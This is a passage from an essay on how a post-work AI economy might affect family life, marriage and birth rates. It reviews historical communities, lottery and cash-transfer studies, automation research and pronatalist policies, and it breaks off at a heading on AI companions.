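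Men who keep their jobs but work less fit the forecast much better. Binder's *Gender Convergence in Couples' Time Use Following the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) compares American couples aged 25 to 54 in 2017–19 and 2022–24. Men with partners worked 3.2 fewer paid hours a week in the later period. Those with a child of five or under put all the time they gained into housework and childcare, while those without young children put it mainly into rest and leisure. *The gender convergence restarts, led by dads* (2026), a summary of the same research by the American Institute for Boys and Men, gives figures by education. Fathers of young children who had degrees cut their paid work by six hours a week and did 4.4 more hours of work at home. Fathers without degrees cut their paid hours only slightly but still did 2.7 more hours at home. Among fathers overall, about half of the extra time at home went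 to direct childcare.

Changes in occupations and the spread of remote work explain little of the overall shift. Binder suspects that the pandemic changed what households wanted from fathers, though the data cannot prove it. If so, these fathers worked less because they wanted to be at home, whereas men who lose their jobs do not choose their free time. This could explain why these fathers gave so much more of their extra time to their families than men without jobs do.

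### When everyone else has stopped too

Nearly all this research concerns people who lost or left a job. The Danish men, for example, had held steady full-time jobs for years. The findings, like Lederman's grief for work, may not apply to people who grow up after a takeoff. Young people who have never had a steady job are a closer comparison, but most of their friends are at school or work.

In Britain, unemployment did less harm to people's wellbeing if their partner, the other adults in their home or many people of their own sex in the region were also unemployed. Couples who retire together also tend to be happier than those who retire at different times. Chan and colleagues infer that having no job could do less psychological harm if nobody had one. If AI replaced only some workers, though, the norm to work would probably survive, and those who had lost their jobs would feel its full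 pressure. Their neighbours who still had jobs might also feel worse, as employed people can when unemployment around them rises.

Browning and Heinesen found the opposite pattern for death rates, with job loss raising mortality more where local unemployment was high. One possible reason is that a man who loses his job in a depressed town has less chance of finding another. Having unemployed neighbours may ease his shame, but it doesn't replace his income. A takeoff that made everyone richer would not have this effect, but one that left many people poor could.

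The time-use figures are the hardest to extend to a whole society. In 2007 the average American aged 18 to 65 did 33 hours of paid work a week, and the recession removed only about two of them. If people used all 33 hours as they used those two, they would add about sixteen hours of leisure, ten of housework and other unpaid work, and less than two of childcare. The ten hours are probably an overestimate, because people who lose income in a recession cook and repair things to save money, while people living on the proceeds of AI could pay for these services or leave them to machines. That would free most of the ten hours, and data from a recession don't show whether people would spend them with their children or watching television.

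## Classes and societies organised around family instead of work

Most people in those studies had expected to have a job and had neighbours with jobs. Some classes and communities have never derived their status from paid work, so they are better evidence of what might replace it. Collier bases the case against a family-centred future on three of them: courtiers at Versailles and St Petersburg, rich women in an American city in the early 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston.

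### Respect for what you do and for who you are

Collier thinks people need respect more than personal growth or a great cause, and a job is one way to earn it. A waitress can be respected for her skill by people who know nothing about her family. Collier cites *Working*, Studs Terkel's book of interviews with people in Chicago in the early 1970s. Many of them minded bosses who treated them like robots more than they minded repetitive tasks, and the happiest felt skilled, useful and respected.

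Collier expects that people without jobs would get respect from belonging to a family, a class or a circle of friends, and that this would make them "clannish". Each member's behaviour would affect the reputation of the whole group. If a woman's marriage embarrassed her family, her cousins would lose standing too, so they would have a reason to watch her, gossip about her and put pressure on her. They would also have a reason to keep out newcomers who might lower the group's reputation.

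She objects that such societies leave members little room to be different and find it hard to treat outsiders as equals. She does not say that life in them is miserable. Most societies in history have worked this way, and millions of people are happy in such societies now.

### Versailles and St Petersburg

The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier under Louis XIV, spent much of his life disputing which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and what headgear magistrates could wear in front of dukes. His memoirs describe a court full of plays, operas and week-long feasts, but on Collier's reading people went to see who else was there and which faction they were dressed to support. The historian Antoine Lilti found from the letters and other writings of Paris salon hostesses and their guests that even the salons, famous for philosophy, were mostly places for political gossip. Catherine the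 Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, yet her memoirs describe much the same life in St Petersburg, where people kept track of who was having an affair, who had spoken to whom and who might have offended the empress.

The sociologist Norbert Elias explained this behaviour by the nobles' dependence on the king. The University of Oregon's *From Week 3*, course notes on his book *The Court Society*, summarises the argument. French nobles had once ranked one another by the age of their families, their wealth and their power in the provinces. After a failed revolt in the mid-seventeenth century, they relied on the king for income and prestige, and their rank came to depend on how close they were to him. Court life was also ruinously expensive, so they needed his favour even more. According to Macmillan's *Life at Versailles*, Louis required great nobles to attend him for part of every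 year, and the highest-ranking competed for the honour of handing him his shirt.

If Elias is right, courtiers fought over rank because one man controlled the money, not simply because they had nothing else to do. Later historians have found the French nobles less helpless than he thought, since a few families held the top offices almost as hereditary property. Quarrels over precedence were milder in Vienna, where nobles took more part in government and the emperor could replace his courtiers. Nobles in both places lived on income from land and office and had no trade, so idleness cannot explain the difference.

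Marriage at Versailles was largely a matter of rank and money. *Mothers-in-Law between Epée, Robe and Finance* describes how the leading families regularly alternated between marrying their equals and marrying the daughters of judges or newly rich financiers.

The families of French dukes and peers had many children at first, but spent little time on the daily care of babies. Meyer reports in *Limitation des naissances en France à l'époque moderne* that the wives married at about 20, compared with about 24 for French women generally, and sent their babies to wet nurses. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, so women who did not breastfeed had babies closer together, and these families had more children than ordinary families. During the eighteenth century they began to use contraception and their birth rate fell noticeably, although they were still rich and had no need to work.

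Inheritance rules may have mattered more than leisure. Genealogies of British peers from 1650 to 1882 show that families were more likely to have children if a legal settlement reserved the estate for an heir not yet born.

### Rich women in the 1980s

For *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), Ostrander interviewed upper-class women in a Midwestern city. Collier describes the book as about the best modern study of a society built on relationships. The husbands had jobs, even if the job was managing the family's money. Only one of the women had a job, and none had grown up expecting to have one.

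They hosted dinners, supported their husbands and belonged to the same few clubs. They spent most of their time volunteering, which meant sitting on the boards of the opera, the symphony and the hospitals and raising money from other rich people. They reached the better boards through the Junior League, an exclusive women's service organisation. About a third disliked the work but felt obliged to do it, and several admitted that it achieved little. One said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Many also did not want the charities' paid staff, or the people the charities served, to have much say in running the charities.

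Older people who volunteer tend to feel better for it, and most of the women Ostrander studied enjoyed it too. But these women treated volunteering as a duty of their class, and Collier is disturbed that people with every material advantage spent so much time on it.

Ostrander concluded that the women were subservient to their husbands and to their duty to bear and raise children. Yet childcare did not fill their days, because their children went to boarding school. The mothers put more effort into making sure their children married suitable people. McGraw Hill's *Social Class and Families*, a sociology textbook, describes how rich parents went from choosing their children's spouses to using private schools and debutante balls to control whom their children met. In a sample of *New York Times* wedding announcements from 1962 to 1972, 70 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women had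 attended private schools. One of the women in Ostrander's study still called herself an outsider 20 years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families.

The same behaviour appears in Kansas City, which Collier does not discuss. *Betty Ann Tittle Tattle Reproduces the Upper Class*, a thesis on the city between 1924 and 1934, describes gossip and exclusion as part of rich women's everyday life. It opens with a 1932 magazine joke about a woman sweetly kissing an acquaintance whose application to a bridge club she plans to block.

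More recent research suggests that such women behave differently when society changes. Raxlen and Sherman (2020), in *Labor, Lifestyle, and the "Ladies Who Lunch"*, drew mainly on interviews with 18 wealthy stay-at-home mothers in New York. By then, even rich women were expected to have careers, and the upper class had become more diverse and justified its position by talent and effort. Earlier studies had found women maintaining a closed circle, but these mothers worked on giving their children the habits needed to succeed in a competitive society. They also struggled to present what they did all day as real work.

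Like Ostrander's women, the New York mothers had money and no job, but they used their time to prepare their children for careers. After a takeoff there might be no careers to prepare for. Rich families could then go back to keeping their social circle exclusive, or find something else for their children to compete over.

### The West End of Boston

The West Enders had jobs but did not get their social standing from them. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958, shortly before the city demolished the neighbourhood, and described them in *The Urban Villagers* (1962). Most of the men did unskilled or semi-skilled work that could end at any time. They worked enough to pay for the life they wanted and otherwise thought little about their jobs. In the evenings, siblings, cousins, in-laws and a few old friends gathered in someone's flat and talked until late, mostly about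 other people.

Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of the book, explains that these circles began in childhood, with boys and girls in separate groups, and formed again soon after marriage. West Enders cared most about friendship and did not look to marriage for companionship. McGraw Hill adds that the couple and their children were in many ways secondary to the wider family. At gatherings the men sat in one room and the women in another, and a wife got much of her help and emotional support from her mother, who usually lived nearby.

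This closeness came with pressure to conform. Other boys might bully a boy who did too well at school. Friends disapproved of a man who saved money for himself instead of spending it on entertaining them, and made fun of one who preferred serious television drama to boxing. Gans found the West Enders far more conformist than middle-class suburbanites of the time. The West Enders also distrusted anyone who tried to lead, which is one reason they never organised effectively against the demolition.

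In 1982, Gans found that the family circle mattered less to the West Enders' sons and daughters. They were better off and no longer needed to borrow money, clothes or food from relatives. Many had moved to the suburbs and lived further apart, and they had less patience with the pressure to conform. Michael Young and Peter Willmott, who had studied working-class London in the 1950s, reported in 1986 that daughters had grown less close to their mothers after families moved away.

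The West Enders were close partly because they were poor, and they drifted apart when they had more money, which counts against the expectation that abundance would bring families together. Their drifting apart also weakens Collier's prediction, because the wealth that might end work could also free people from the relatives who police them. However, the younger generation had jobs, where they could find respect outside the family, so their experience does not show what money does when there is no work.

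### Adam Smith and free friendship

Collier's explanation of why relationships became freer comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers Adam Smith, David Hume and Adam Ferguson. They asked whether friendship could survive in a society based on buying and selling, and concluded that commerce made true friendship possible. Before impersonal markets and government offices existed, people needed kin and allies to survive, so every relationship was also a bargain. A farmer who depended on his cousin's help at harvest could not risk quarrelling with him, however much he disliked him.

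People who can sell their labour to strangers can choose their friends because they like them. Smith called this basis for friendship "natural sympathy", and thought it could extend into a morality that covered everyone, not just one's family or lord. Collier concludes that relationships became freer because less depended on them. If relationships had to provide everything that work now provides, people would lose some of that freedom.

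But Smith's argument is about material need, and a secure income for every adult could remove that need without wages. Nobody would have to please a cousin to eat. Collier answers that people who rely on relationships for all their identity and belonging are still dependent, even when they have enough money, and she cites Ostrander's women as proof.

Those women, though, had husbands who supported them or family money to protect. The courtiers lived partly on royal favour, and the West Enders borrowed from relatives. In all three of Collier's cases, people relied for money on the same ties they guarded. In a post-work society with a basic income, people would have an income that did not depend on pleasing anyone, but they could not earn respect through work. None of the three groups was in that position. Collier may be right that the need for respect would be enough to make people clannish,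 but these cases do not separate it from the need for money.

### Other weaknesses in the argument

Collier could have chosen less gloomy cases. She leaves out today's very rich because most of them work or socialise with people who do. She also leaves out retirees, who mostly live well without jobs and are not known for policing one another, although many still get some of their status from their former careers.

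All three groups also lived alongside people who worked. Ostrander's women volunteered partly because it set them apart from people of lower social status. If nobody worked, that distinction would disappear, though people might find others.

Inherited rank is another explanation. Saint-Simon was born a duke's son in a system that had ranked families for centuries, and he would probably have defended his position even with a full-time job. Collier acknowledges that a world without work would not inevitably produce such courtiers, and that modern society would start from "a much saner" place. People with jobs also guard rank. Employers favour graduates of elite universities, and professions control who can join.

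To show that relying on relationships makes people more exclusive, Collier needs to compare people who rely on them with similar people who rely on work. Gans's comparison with the suburbs comes closest, but the suburbanites differed from the West Enders in class and often in ethnic background. Gans attributed most of what he saw to class. The *Commentary* reviewer thought that belonging to a low-status nationality probably added to the West Enders' distrust of outsiders. Ambitious people had also already left the neighbourhood, and those who stayed were the ones it suited, so the West End may look more uniform than it would have if nobody had been able to leave.

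### Ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, make up about one in seven Israelis. Their communities honour men for studying religious texts, and many men keep studying full time for years after they marry. The state has supported them through child allowances, subsidised daycare and grants to religious colleges. In the early 2020s, a little over half of working-age Haredi men had jobs, compared with about four in five Haredi women. Many wives therefore earn most of the family's income and also do most of the childcare.

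Around 2020, ultra-Orthodox women in Israel were having about six and a half children each, compared with about two and a half for other Jewish women. Couples usually meet through matchmakers and marry young, and promising scholars are prized as husbands. The communities regulate dress, schooling and internet use. People who leave may lose their family and friends and enter the job market with little secular education. Much of this fits Collier's description, but scholarship lets men earn respect through what they do, even though it doesn't pay a normal wage.

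The economist Eli Berman, in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000), asked why ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel would study until the age of about 40 while their families lived in poverty. Students could defer military service, but many kept studying long after they needed the deferment. Berman argues that the community works like a club that insures its members with charity, loans and help in illness. It has to keep out people who would take help without giving any, and such people would be unlikely to give up years of wages to prove their commitment.

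Rules that limit what members can earn or enjoy outside the group also mean that they give up less when they spend time raising children. In Becker's terms, the rules lower the price of a child, and Berman thought this helped to explain the large families. His theory also implies that subsidies can backfire. If the state pays men to study, they give up less for each year of study, so they have to study for longer to show the same commitment.

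Israel cut its child allowances sharply from 2002. Over the next dozen years or so, employment among ultra-Orthodox men rose from somewhat over a third to about half, and births per ultra-Orthodox woman fell from about seven and a half to fewer than seven. The cuts were probably not the only cause, since other things were changing too, including women's education. Ultra-Orthodox women still had far more children than other Israelis, which suggests that the money supported large families but was not the main reason for them.

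In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting ultra-Orthodox religious students from military service, and that it could not fund colleges for students without a valid exemption. The ruling put in doubt arrangements that successive governments had kept in place for decades and that families had planned their lives around.

### Citizens of the Gulf states

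The citizens of the Gulf monarchies may be the closest thing to a rich post-work society, because oil has paid for much of what the state provides and foreigners do much of the labour. Most citizens with jobs have still gone to work, but often in posts the state created partly to share out the oil money. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 the public sector employed more than 60 per cent of the national workforce in most Gulf states, and 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates.

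Government employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees, which researchers attribute to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Many young people preferred to wait for a government post than take a private one, which helps to explain high youth unemployment in the region. These findings show that people can be content in an easy, well-paid job. They are much weaker evidence about people with no job, or about how much of the contentment comes from free time and how much from money. Collier wants to know more about Gulf men in particular, but has not found good ethnographies of them.

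Easy jobs and generous public benefits did not keep families large in Saudi Arabia. The United Nations estimates that women there had about seven children each around 1980 and between two and two and a half in the early 2020s. Most of the fall came before oil prices collapsed in 2014, so a shortage of public money is not the main explanation. Girls were staying in school longer and marrying later. The Saudi figures include foreign residents, but most residents are citizens. In the Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners outnumber citizens, so the national birth rate is a poor guide to how many children citizens have.

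Governments have tried to increase the number of citizen families. Since the 1990s the Emirates have offered grants to Emirati men who marry Emirati women, and in December 2024 they set up a Ministry of Family whose tasks include raising the birth rate. The marriage grants support part of Collier's argument, that a state has a reason to care whom its citizens marry when citizenship brings a share of the country's wealth.

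The price of oil fell by more than half after mid-2014, and Gulf governments tried to save money and move citizens into private jobs. Chan and colleagues report that this was difficult, partly because citizens who were used to government salaries would not accept what private employers offered. When the public objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, governments often restricted civic life and increased repression. In September 2016 Saudi Arabia cut the allowances of government employees, and it restored them seven months later. In 2020 it tripled its value-added tax to 15 per cent and ended a cost-of-living payment.

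### Rules and free time

Berman put ultra-Orthodox births in the early 1980s at about six and a half per woman, close to the figure for 2020. Over roughly the same period the Saudi figure fell by about two thirds. Both societies are religious, value family highly and have relied on public money. One important difference is that ultra-Orthodox communities expect early marriage and many children, limit the alternatives and make it hard to leave. The two societies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but births among the French dukes also fell while they still had wealth and leisure. Strict community rules seem to do more than free time to keep family at the centre of life.

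A takeoff could give people time and money, but not the rules these communities lived by. It might even weaken such rules, as prosperity did for the West Enders' children. The effect could depend on how the money reaches people. The West Enders' children earned wages they could take to the suburbs, while funding for religious colleges reached ultra-Orthodox men only while they kept studying. An unconditional payment to each adult would be more like the wages, and would make it easier to leave a family or community that demanded too much.

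Even where family came first, men usually spent their days on other things. Courtiers attended the king, West End men went to work and then to their friends, and ultra-Orthodox men go to the study hall. Women did most of the childcare or paid others to do it. Romance was seldom the centre of life either. If people after a takeoff did spend their days on love and raising children, they would be living in a largely new way.

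All these groups were also vulnerable to whoever paid them. A courtier could lose the king's favour, and a wife could lose her husband. Ultra-Orthodox parties have protected their subsidies for decades by joining governing coalitions, but the courts still put part of the funding at risk. Gulf citizens have had much less political power and could do little but protest when their governments cut back. People living on the proceeds of AI could no longer threaten to stop working, so they would need something stronger than the goodwill of the government or company that paid them.

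## What changes how many people marry and have children

For people who don't live by the strict rules of ultra-Orthodox life, the forecast depends on whether money and free time are enough to make them marry and have children. Researchers have counted the marriages and births that followed when lotteries, dividends, government bonuses and a pandemic gave people more money or free time.

### Yearly rates and completed families

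Women worldwide had about five children each on average in 1950 and have a little over two now, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). Two thirds of the world's people live in countries where the average is below two. If the average stayed at 1.5, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before.

The fertility figure in the news is usually the total fertility rate, which adds up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year. Completed fertility is the average number of children a generation of women has had by its mid-forties. The two can differ for decades if people change the age at which they have children. In richer regions, and in countries such as China and India, the average age of mothers has risen by about three years since 1995, or about a tenth of a year every year, according to Global Issues'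 *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). At that pace, postponed births lower the total fertility rate by about a tenth, so women who will end up with two children each show a rate of about 1.8. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 2, even though women are not having more children over their lifetimes.

Delay explains only part of the fall in birth rates. Geruso and Spears find that completed fertility, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes, has fallen too, and that it has not recovered anywhere it has become low. It has risen from higher levels, as in the United States, where women born around 1910 had about 2.3 children each and those born in the early 1930s, the mothers of the baby boom, had more than three.

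Completed fertility can fall because more women have no children or because mothers have fewer each. *Childless or Child-fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025) separates these two causes. Suppose nine in ten women become mothers and have 2.2 children each, an average of about 2 per woman. If only eight in ten become mothers and they have two each, the average falls to 1.6, and the rise in childlessness accounts for a little over half of the fall. In practice, both causes have contributed.

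A forecast of completed fertility is not enough to predict how many people will raise children. Completed fertility is the same if every woman has one child or if half have two and the rest have none, but nearly everyone raises a child in the first case, while about half of adults do not in the second.

### Lottery winners

In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) followed Swedes who played lotteries between 1986 and 2011, when they were aged 18 to 44. The researchers compared winners only with players who had the same chance of each prize, for example because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, equalled between five and six years of the median adult's disposable income.

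Such a prize raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Most of the effect seems to come from men with below-median incomes. After ten years, male winners had on average 0.056 more children, an increase of 14 per cent. The estimates for women were also positive but too small to distinguish from zero, and the study could not establish that the effect on births differs between men and women.

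Winning the lottery almost doubled married women's chance of divorcing within two years, from a base of 4 per cent. The difference had disappeared after ten years, so the money probably hastened the end of marriages that were already failing. The increase came from women with low incomes, which fits the idea that a secure income for every adult would let some people leave partners they now depend on.

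American results differ less by sex. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used the tax records of more than 888,000 people who won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. For single winners, $100,000 raised the chance of being married a year later by 2.7 percentage points, about as much as it would normally rise in a year. The effect was similar for men and women. Prizes above $250,000 raised the chance by 8.8 points, and still larger prizes did not raise it further. About half the effect faded within five years, partly because some of the new marriages ended and partly because some winners had only married sooner than they otherwise would have. Divorce rose only in states where a court can let the winner keep more than half of the prize.

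Slightly more lottery winners had a baby in the year after the win, but after five years they had no more children than anyone else. Bulman and colleagues could rule out even one extra child for every hundred people who won $100,000, and they found a faint increase only among people who won more than a million dollars. The winners who had a baby sooner were much less likely than other new parents to work or study in the following years. They seem to have used the money to stay at home with a child they would have had later.

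Cesarini and colleagues combined the Swedish and American results with a study of Taiwanese lottery players. On average, winning $100,000 raised a single person's chance of being married five years later by 1.2 percentage points and led to about one extra child per hundred winners. They also describe an 1832 lottery in which the state of Georgia gave away plots of land, each worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. Winners had on average 0.18 more children than losers, at a time when families were much larger.

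A post-work income could be larger than these prizes and last for life. Cesarini and colleagues make the two easier to compare by converting each prize into yearly payments over 20 years. On that scale, an extra 100,000 kronor a year would take a Swede from the middle of the income distribution to about the top tenth. If the effect grows in proportion to the money, the Swedish results imply that this would raise births by about 14 per cent over ten years. An increase of that size would raise Sweden's total fertility rate from its 2024 level of 1.43 to about 1.6. The combined estimate from the three countries is less than half as large and would raise the rate to about 1.5.

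Cesarini and colleagues also consider what would happen if everyone got the money. If people choose partners by economic rank, making everybody richer would hardly change how many marry. If people are waiting to marry until they feel secure, it would help many of them, especially men with low incomes. The Swedish data don't show which is right. The American effect stops growing at around $250,000, which somewhat supports the idea that people want enough money before they marry, but what counts as enough may rise as everyone gets richer.

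Most winners keep their jobs, so these studies test money much better than they test free time.

### Dividends and monthly payments

Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state oil fund, usually one or two thousand dollars. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that found higher birth rates for two years after a larger payment. The rise was greatest among poorer people and in first births. A second study, *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, compares Alaska with other states before and after the dividend began and finds more births and shorter gaps between them. Shorter gaps temporarily raise the yearly birth rate even if families end up no larger. A baby born in the qualifying year also receives a dividend, so the scheme is partly a child allowance.

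Trials of monthly cash payments have found smaller effects on births. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 Americans with low incomes, aged 21 to 40, $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment did not lead people to have more babies or make them more likely to want a pregnancy soon, and the researchers could rule out a rise in births of more than about 15 per cent. Parents who got $1,000 did spend about 13 per cent more on things for their children, and they supervised them more closely. As in Becker's model, parents used the extra money to spend more on each child rather than to have more children. Three years of payments may also be too short to persuade people to take on a child for life.

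Costanzo and colleagues studied 1,000 American mothers in poverty who had just given birth. Four hundred received $333 a month and the rest $20. Three years later, 25.8 per cent of the mothers receiving $333 and 23.7 per cent of those receiving $20 had had another baby, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Income Support, Marriage, and Family Stability*, Shah, Gennetian and colleagues found that in the same trial the larger payment led more mothers to marry the baby's father within a year. Costanzo and colleagues report that this difference in marriage did not last in later surveys.

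Payments that depend on the number of children usually raise births, according to the review of earlier research in *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil*. In Argentina, a monthly payment per child led poor families who already had a child to have more, but it did not significantly change whether childless couples started a family.

The effect of a basic income on births would therefore depend on whether children received it. Suppose the state paid every person $12,000 a year from birth, and a child needed $15,000 of goods a year. The parents would have to pay only $3,000 themselves, compared with the full $15,000 if only adults received the income. None of these trials paid close to $12,000 a year for a child.

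### Time at home

The pandemic kept millions of people at home, and in the United States the government also sent them money. Martha Bailey, Janet Currie and Hannes Schwandt estimated that American-born women had 31,000 fewer babies in 2020 than the earlier trend implied, and 71,000 more in 2021, or about 2 per cent of all US births that year. First births and births to women under 25 rose most, so some women had probably started families sooner than they had planned. Among older women, the rise was largest for graduates and for those in their early thirties. Births also rose in several Nordic countries in 2021, but in Italy and Spain they dropped sharply around the end of 2020. The American total fertility rate has since fallen below its 2021 level, to about 1.6.

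Stanford economist Steven Davis and his colleagues surveyed adults in around 40 countries and estimated that a woman has 0.32 more children over her lifetime if she and her partner both work from home at least one day a week than if neither does. This is far larger than the effect of a lottery prize, but the couples weren't randomly assigned to work from home, and people who want children may look for jobs that allow it. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, considers the effect ambiguous because remote technology can make the day more flexible but can also let work spread into every hour of it. People without jobs would have the flexibility without work intruding on their time, so the evidence on home working somewhat supports the forecast.

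Machines could also free time at home. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on domestic tasks, with 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for care. Parents would still have to do most of the childcare for at least the next decade.

### Robots and insecure work

Unlike people who work from home and keep their income, people who lose a job to a machine may get free time without security, and there could be many of them in the early years of a takeoff. In *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) linked Sweden's population registers for 1994 to 2017 to the number of industrial robots in each industry, to see whether people in industries that added more robots were more or less likely to marry, have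 children or divorce.

On average, robot use made little difference, because its effects on people with different levels of education cancelled out. The table shows how much the rate of each event changes when robot use in a person's industry rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| Education | First child | Marriage | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, basic | +1% | +2% | +5% |
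| Women, middle | −3% | +1% | +3% |
| Women, degree | +3% | +3% | −14% |
| Men, basic | −6% | −2% | +6% |
| Men, middle | −1% | 0% | −5% |
| Men, degree | +5% | +3% | −12% |

Graduates in these industries often gained from automation because companies needed people to program the robots and supervise the work. People with less schooling were more likely to see their wages stall or to move to a worse job.

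The effects were larger for people who had left jobs in robot-heavy industries and were not working. To separate the influence of technology from that of Swedish conditions, Matysiak and colleagues predicted robot adoption in Sweden from adoption in the same industries in Finland. By this method, a rise of one standard deviation in robot adoption made men without work 17 per cent less likely to have a first child in any given period and 13 per cent less likely to marry. For women, the estimated fall in first births was 12 per cent, though this is less certain. Before 2011, the registers did not record whether unmarried couples lived together, so part of the fall in marriages may reflect couples who moved in together without marrying.

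Even so, robots explain little of the fall in Sweden's total fertility rate from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. They affected few workers, most of whom found other jobs, and Swedish unions and unemployment benefits probably limited the harm. In other research that Matysiak and colleagues review, robots reduced births in European regions with many low-skilled workers, while births rose in prosperous, highly educated regions. American regions with more robots had more divorces and fewer births within marriage, but more births outside it.

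Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on AI and childbearing is prediction. Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to make many people put off having families, because early evidence suggests that it reduces openings for young graduates, and people tend to wait for steady work. If so, AI would hurt graduates, the group that benefited from robots. Adserà thinks AI will probably widen the gap between people who can afford children and those who can't. For example, workers with skills that complement AI would earn more, and wealthier couples would have better access to fertility clinics that use AI to choose embryos.

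Liang Jianzhang, the chairman of the travel company Trip.com, is more pessimistic. In Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026), he argues that AI will reduce births by making careers more demanding, offering endless personal entertainment, and pushing parents to spend more on education so that their children can compete for jobs. If jobs disappeared, much of the pressure from careers and from preparing children for work would disappear too, but the entertainment would remain.

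### Paying people to have children

Hungary spends about 5 per cent of its GDP on families, according to its government. It has offered couples cheap loans that it writes off if they have enough children, and has exempted mothers of four, and later some mothers with fewer, from income tax for life. Its total fertility rate rose from 1.23 in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021, then fell below 1.4 by 2024. Poland introduced a monthly payment per child in 2016. Its fertility rate rose from 1.29 in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, then fell to about 1.1 in 2024, even though the payments had continued and increased.

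South Korea has spent heavily for two decades trying to raise births. Its fertility rate fell to 0.72 births per woman in 2023, among the lowest ever recorded, before recovering to 0.75 in 2024 and about 0.8 in 2025. Part of the recovery came from couples who had postponed their weddings during the pandemic. The rate is still below its 2018 level of 0.98.

Geruso and Spears explain that policies like these can change the yearly birth rate a lot with little effect on how many children women have over their lives. Suppose 100,000 couples a year have a second child, and the government announces a bonus that may not last. If a fifth of the couples planning a second child next year have it this year instead, 120,000 second children are born this year and 80,000 next year, but every family still ends up the same size. Hungary's figures look somewhat like this, though many of the women who received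 its loans could still have more children.

Government spending does seem to have some lasting effect on births. In his 80,000 Hours conversation with Rodriguez, Wiblin estimates that a country spending a couple of per cent of its output can raise births by 0.2 or 0.3 per woman, and that almost none has managed more. One reason is that a government cannot tell which children would have been born anyway, so it has to pay for them too. To raise the rate from 1.5 to 1.6, it has to pay for sixteen children to get one extra. Wiblin thinks that spending more than 10 per cent of output could have a substantial effect. Few governments could afford this today, but one made rich by AI might be able to.

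### What money does not reach

Payments for children do little for people who have no partner. Wiblin cites figures showing that the share of people aged 25 to 35 in the EU who are in relationships has fallen from 67 per cent in 1990 to 53.5 per cent. If couples had children at the same rate as before, this alone would cut births by about a fifth. The lottery results suggest that money helps some people find a partner, since most of the new American marriages were between people who had not been living at the same address. But money that arrives at 40 often comes too late to help a woman have a child, though it can still help a man. Swedish men and women differed most in births after a win if they were over 35, probably because women's fertility declines earlier.

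Adserà reports that since 2013 the internet has been the most common way for American couples to meet, ahead of introductions through friends. Wiblin suspects that time online has also reduced the time people spend together, and so their chances of meeting a partner. Free time would help only if people spent it with others, and retired and unemployed people mostly do not. AI companions may become another reason to stay at home.

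Parents also expect more of themselves. Between 1965 and 2011, the time American mothers spent on childcare rose from about 10 hours a week to about 14, although far more of them had jobs by then, and fathers' time rose from under 3 hours to 7. Rodriguez, who was six months pregnant, said she already expected to feel guilty about not playing with her child enough. She had spent much of her own childhood playing with friends in car parks and remembered it as wonderful.

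Free time could raise these expectations further, as washing machines once led housewives to wash more. If other parents in the street have all day to spend on their children, a parent who spends three hours may feel neglectful. People might then have one child and devote themselves to it, so the hours spent on childrearing would rise while the number of children fell.

Wiblin thinks births are low mainly because people have better things to do than they used to. He calls money "a terrible explanation" because people in the eighteenth century were much poorer and had about three times as many children. Parents then also gave up less in wages when they spent time on children, which weakens the comparison, but the lottery studies, where wages do not change, still find small effects on births. Better leisure was also the largest factor in Yanagimoto's model of Japan, and a takeoff would probably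 improve leisure further.

Fernández and colleagues' main explanation is that fewer people think a fulfilled life requires children. That belief could change again, but the lottery results give little reason to think that higher incomes would change it.

### Fewer births and the economy

The economic evidence on low birth rates is less alarming than governments' frequent worries about a shrinking workforce suggest. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that countries with lower birth rates have had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and that their total output has not suffered. Within the United States, wages have grown faster in areas with fewer births. They argue that businesses develop and adopt labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Countries and regions with lower birth rates do have more patents for such technology.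 They also studied deaths in the Second World War, which reduced the number of young people for reasons unrelated to later economic growth, and concluded that a shortage of the young matters more than a smaller population.

This evidence covers seven decades in which many countries went from large families to small ones. It can't show what happens if a country stays near one child per woman for several generations.

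If machines did nearly all the work, a shortage of workers would matter even less. Wiblin says he does not worry about low birth rates at all, because he expects AI to replace people in the labour market within decades. Liang disagrees because he thinks innovation depends on a large population and should stay under human control. His objection is stronger if AI remains a tool for human researchers than if it does most of the research itself.

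Pensions are the other common worry about falling births, because fewer workers support each retired person. After a takeoff, the money for pensions would have to come from the owners of the machines, whatever the birth rate.

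## AI companions and AI childcare in use today

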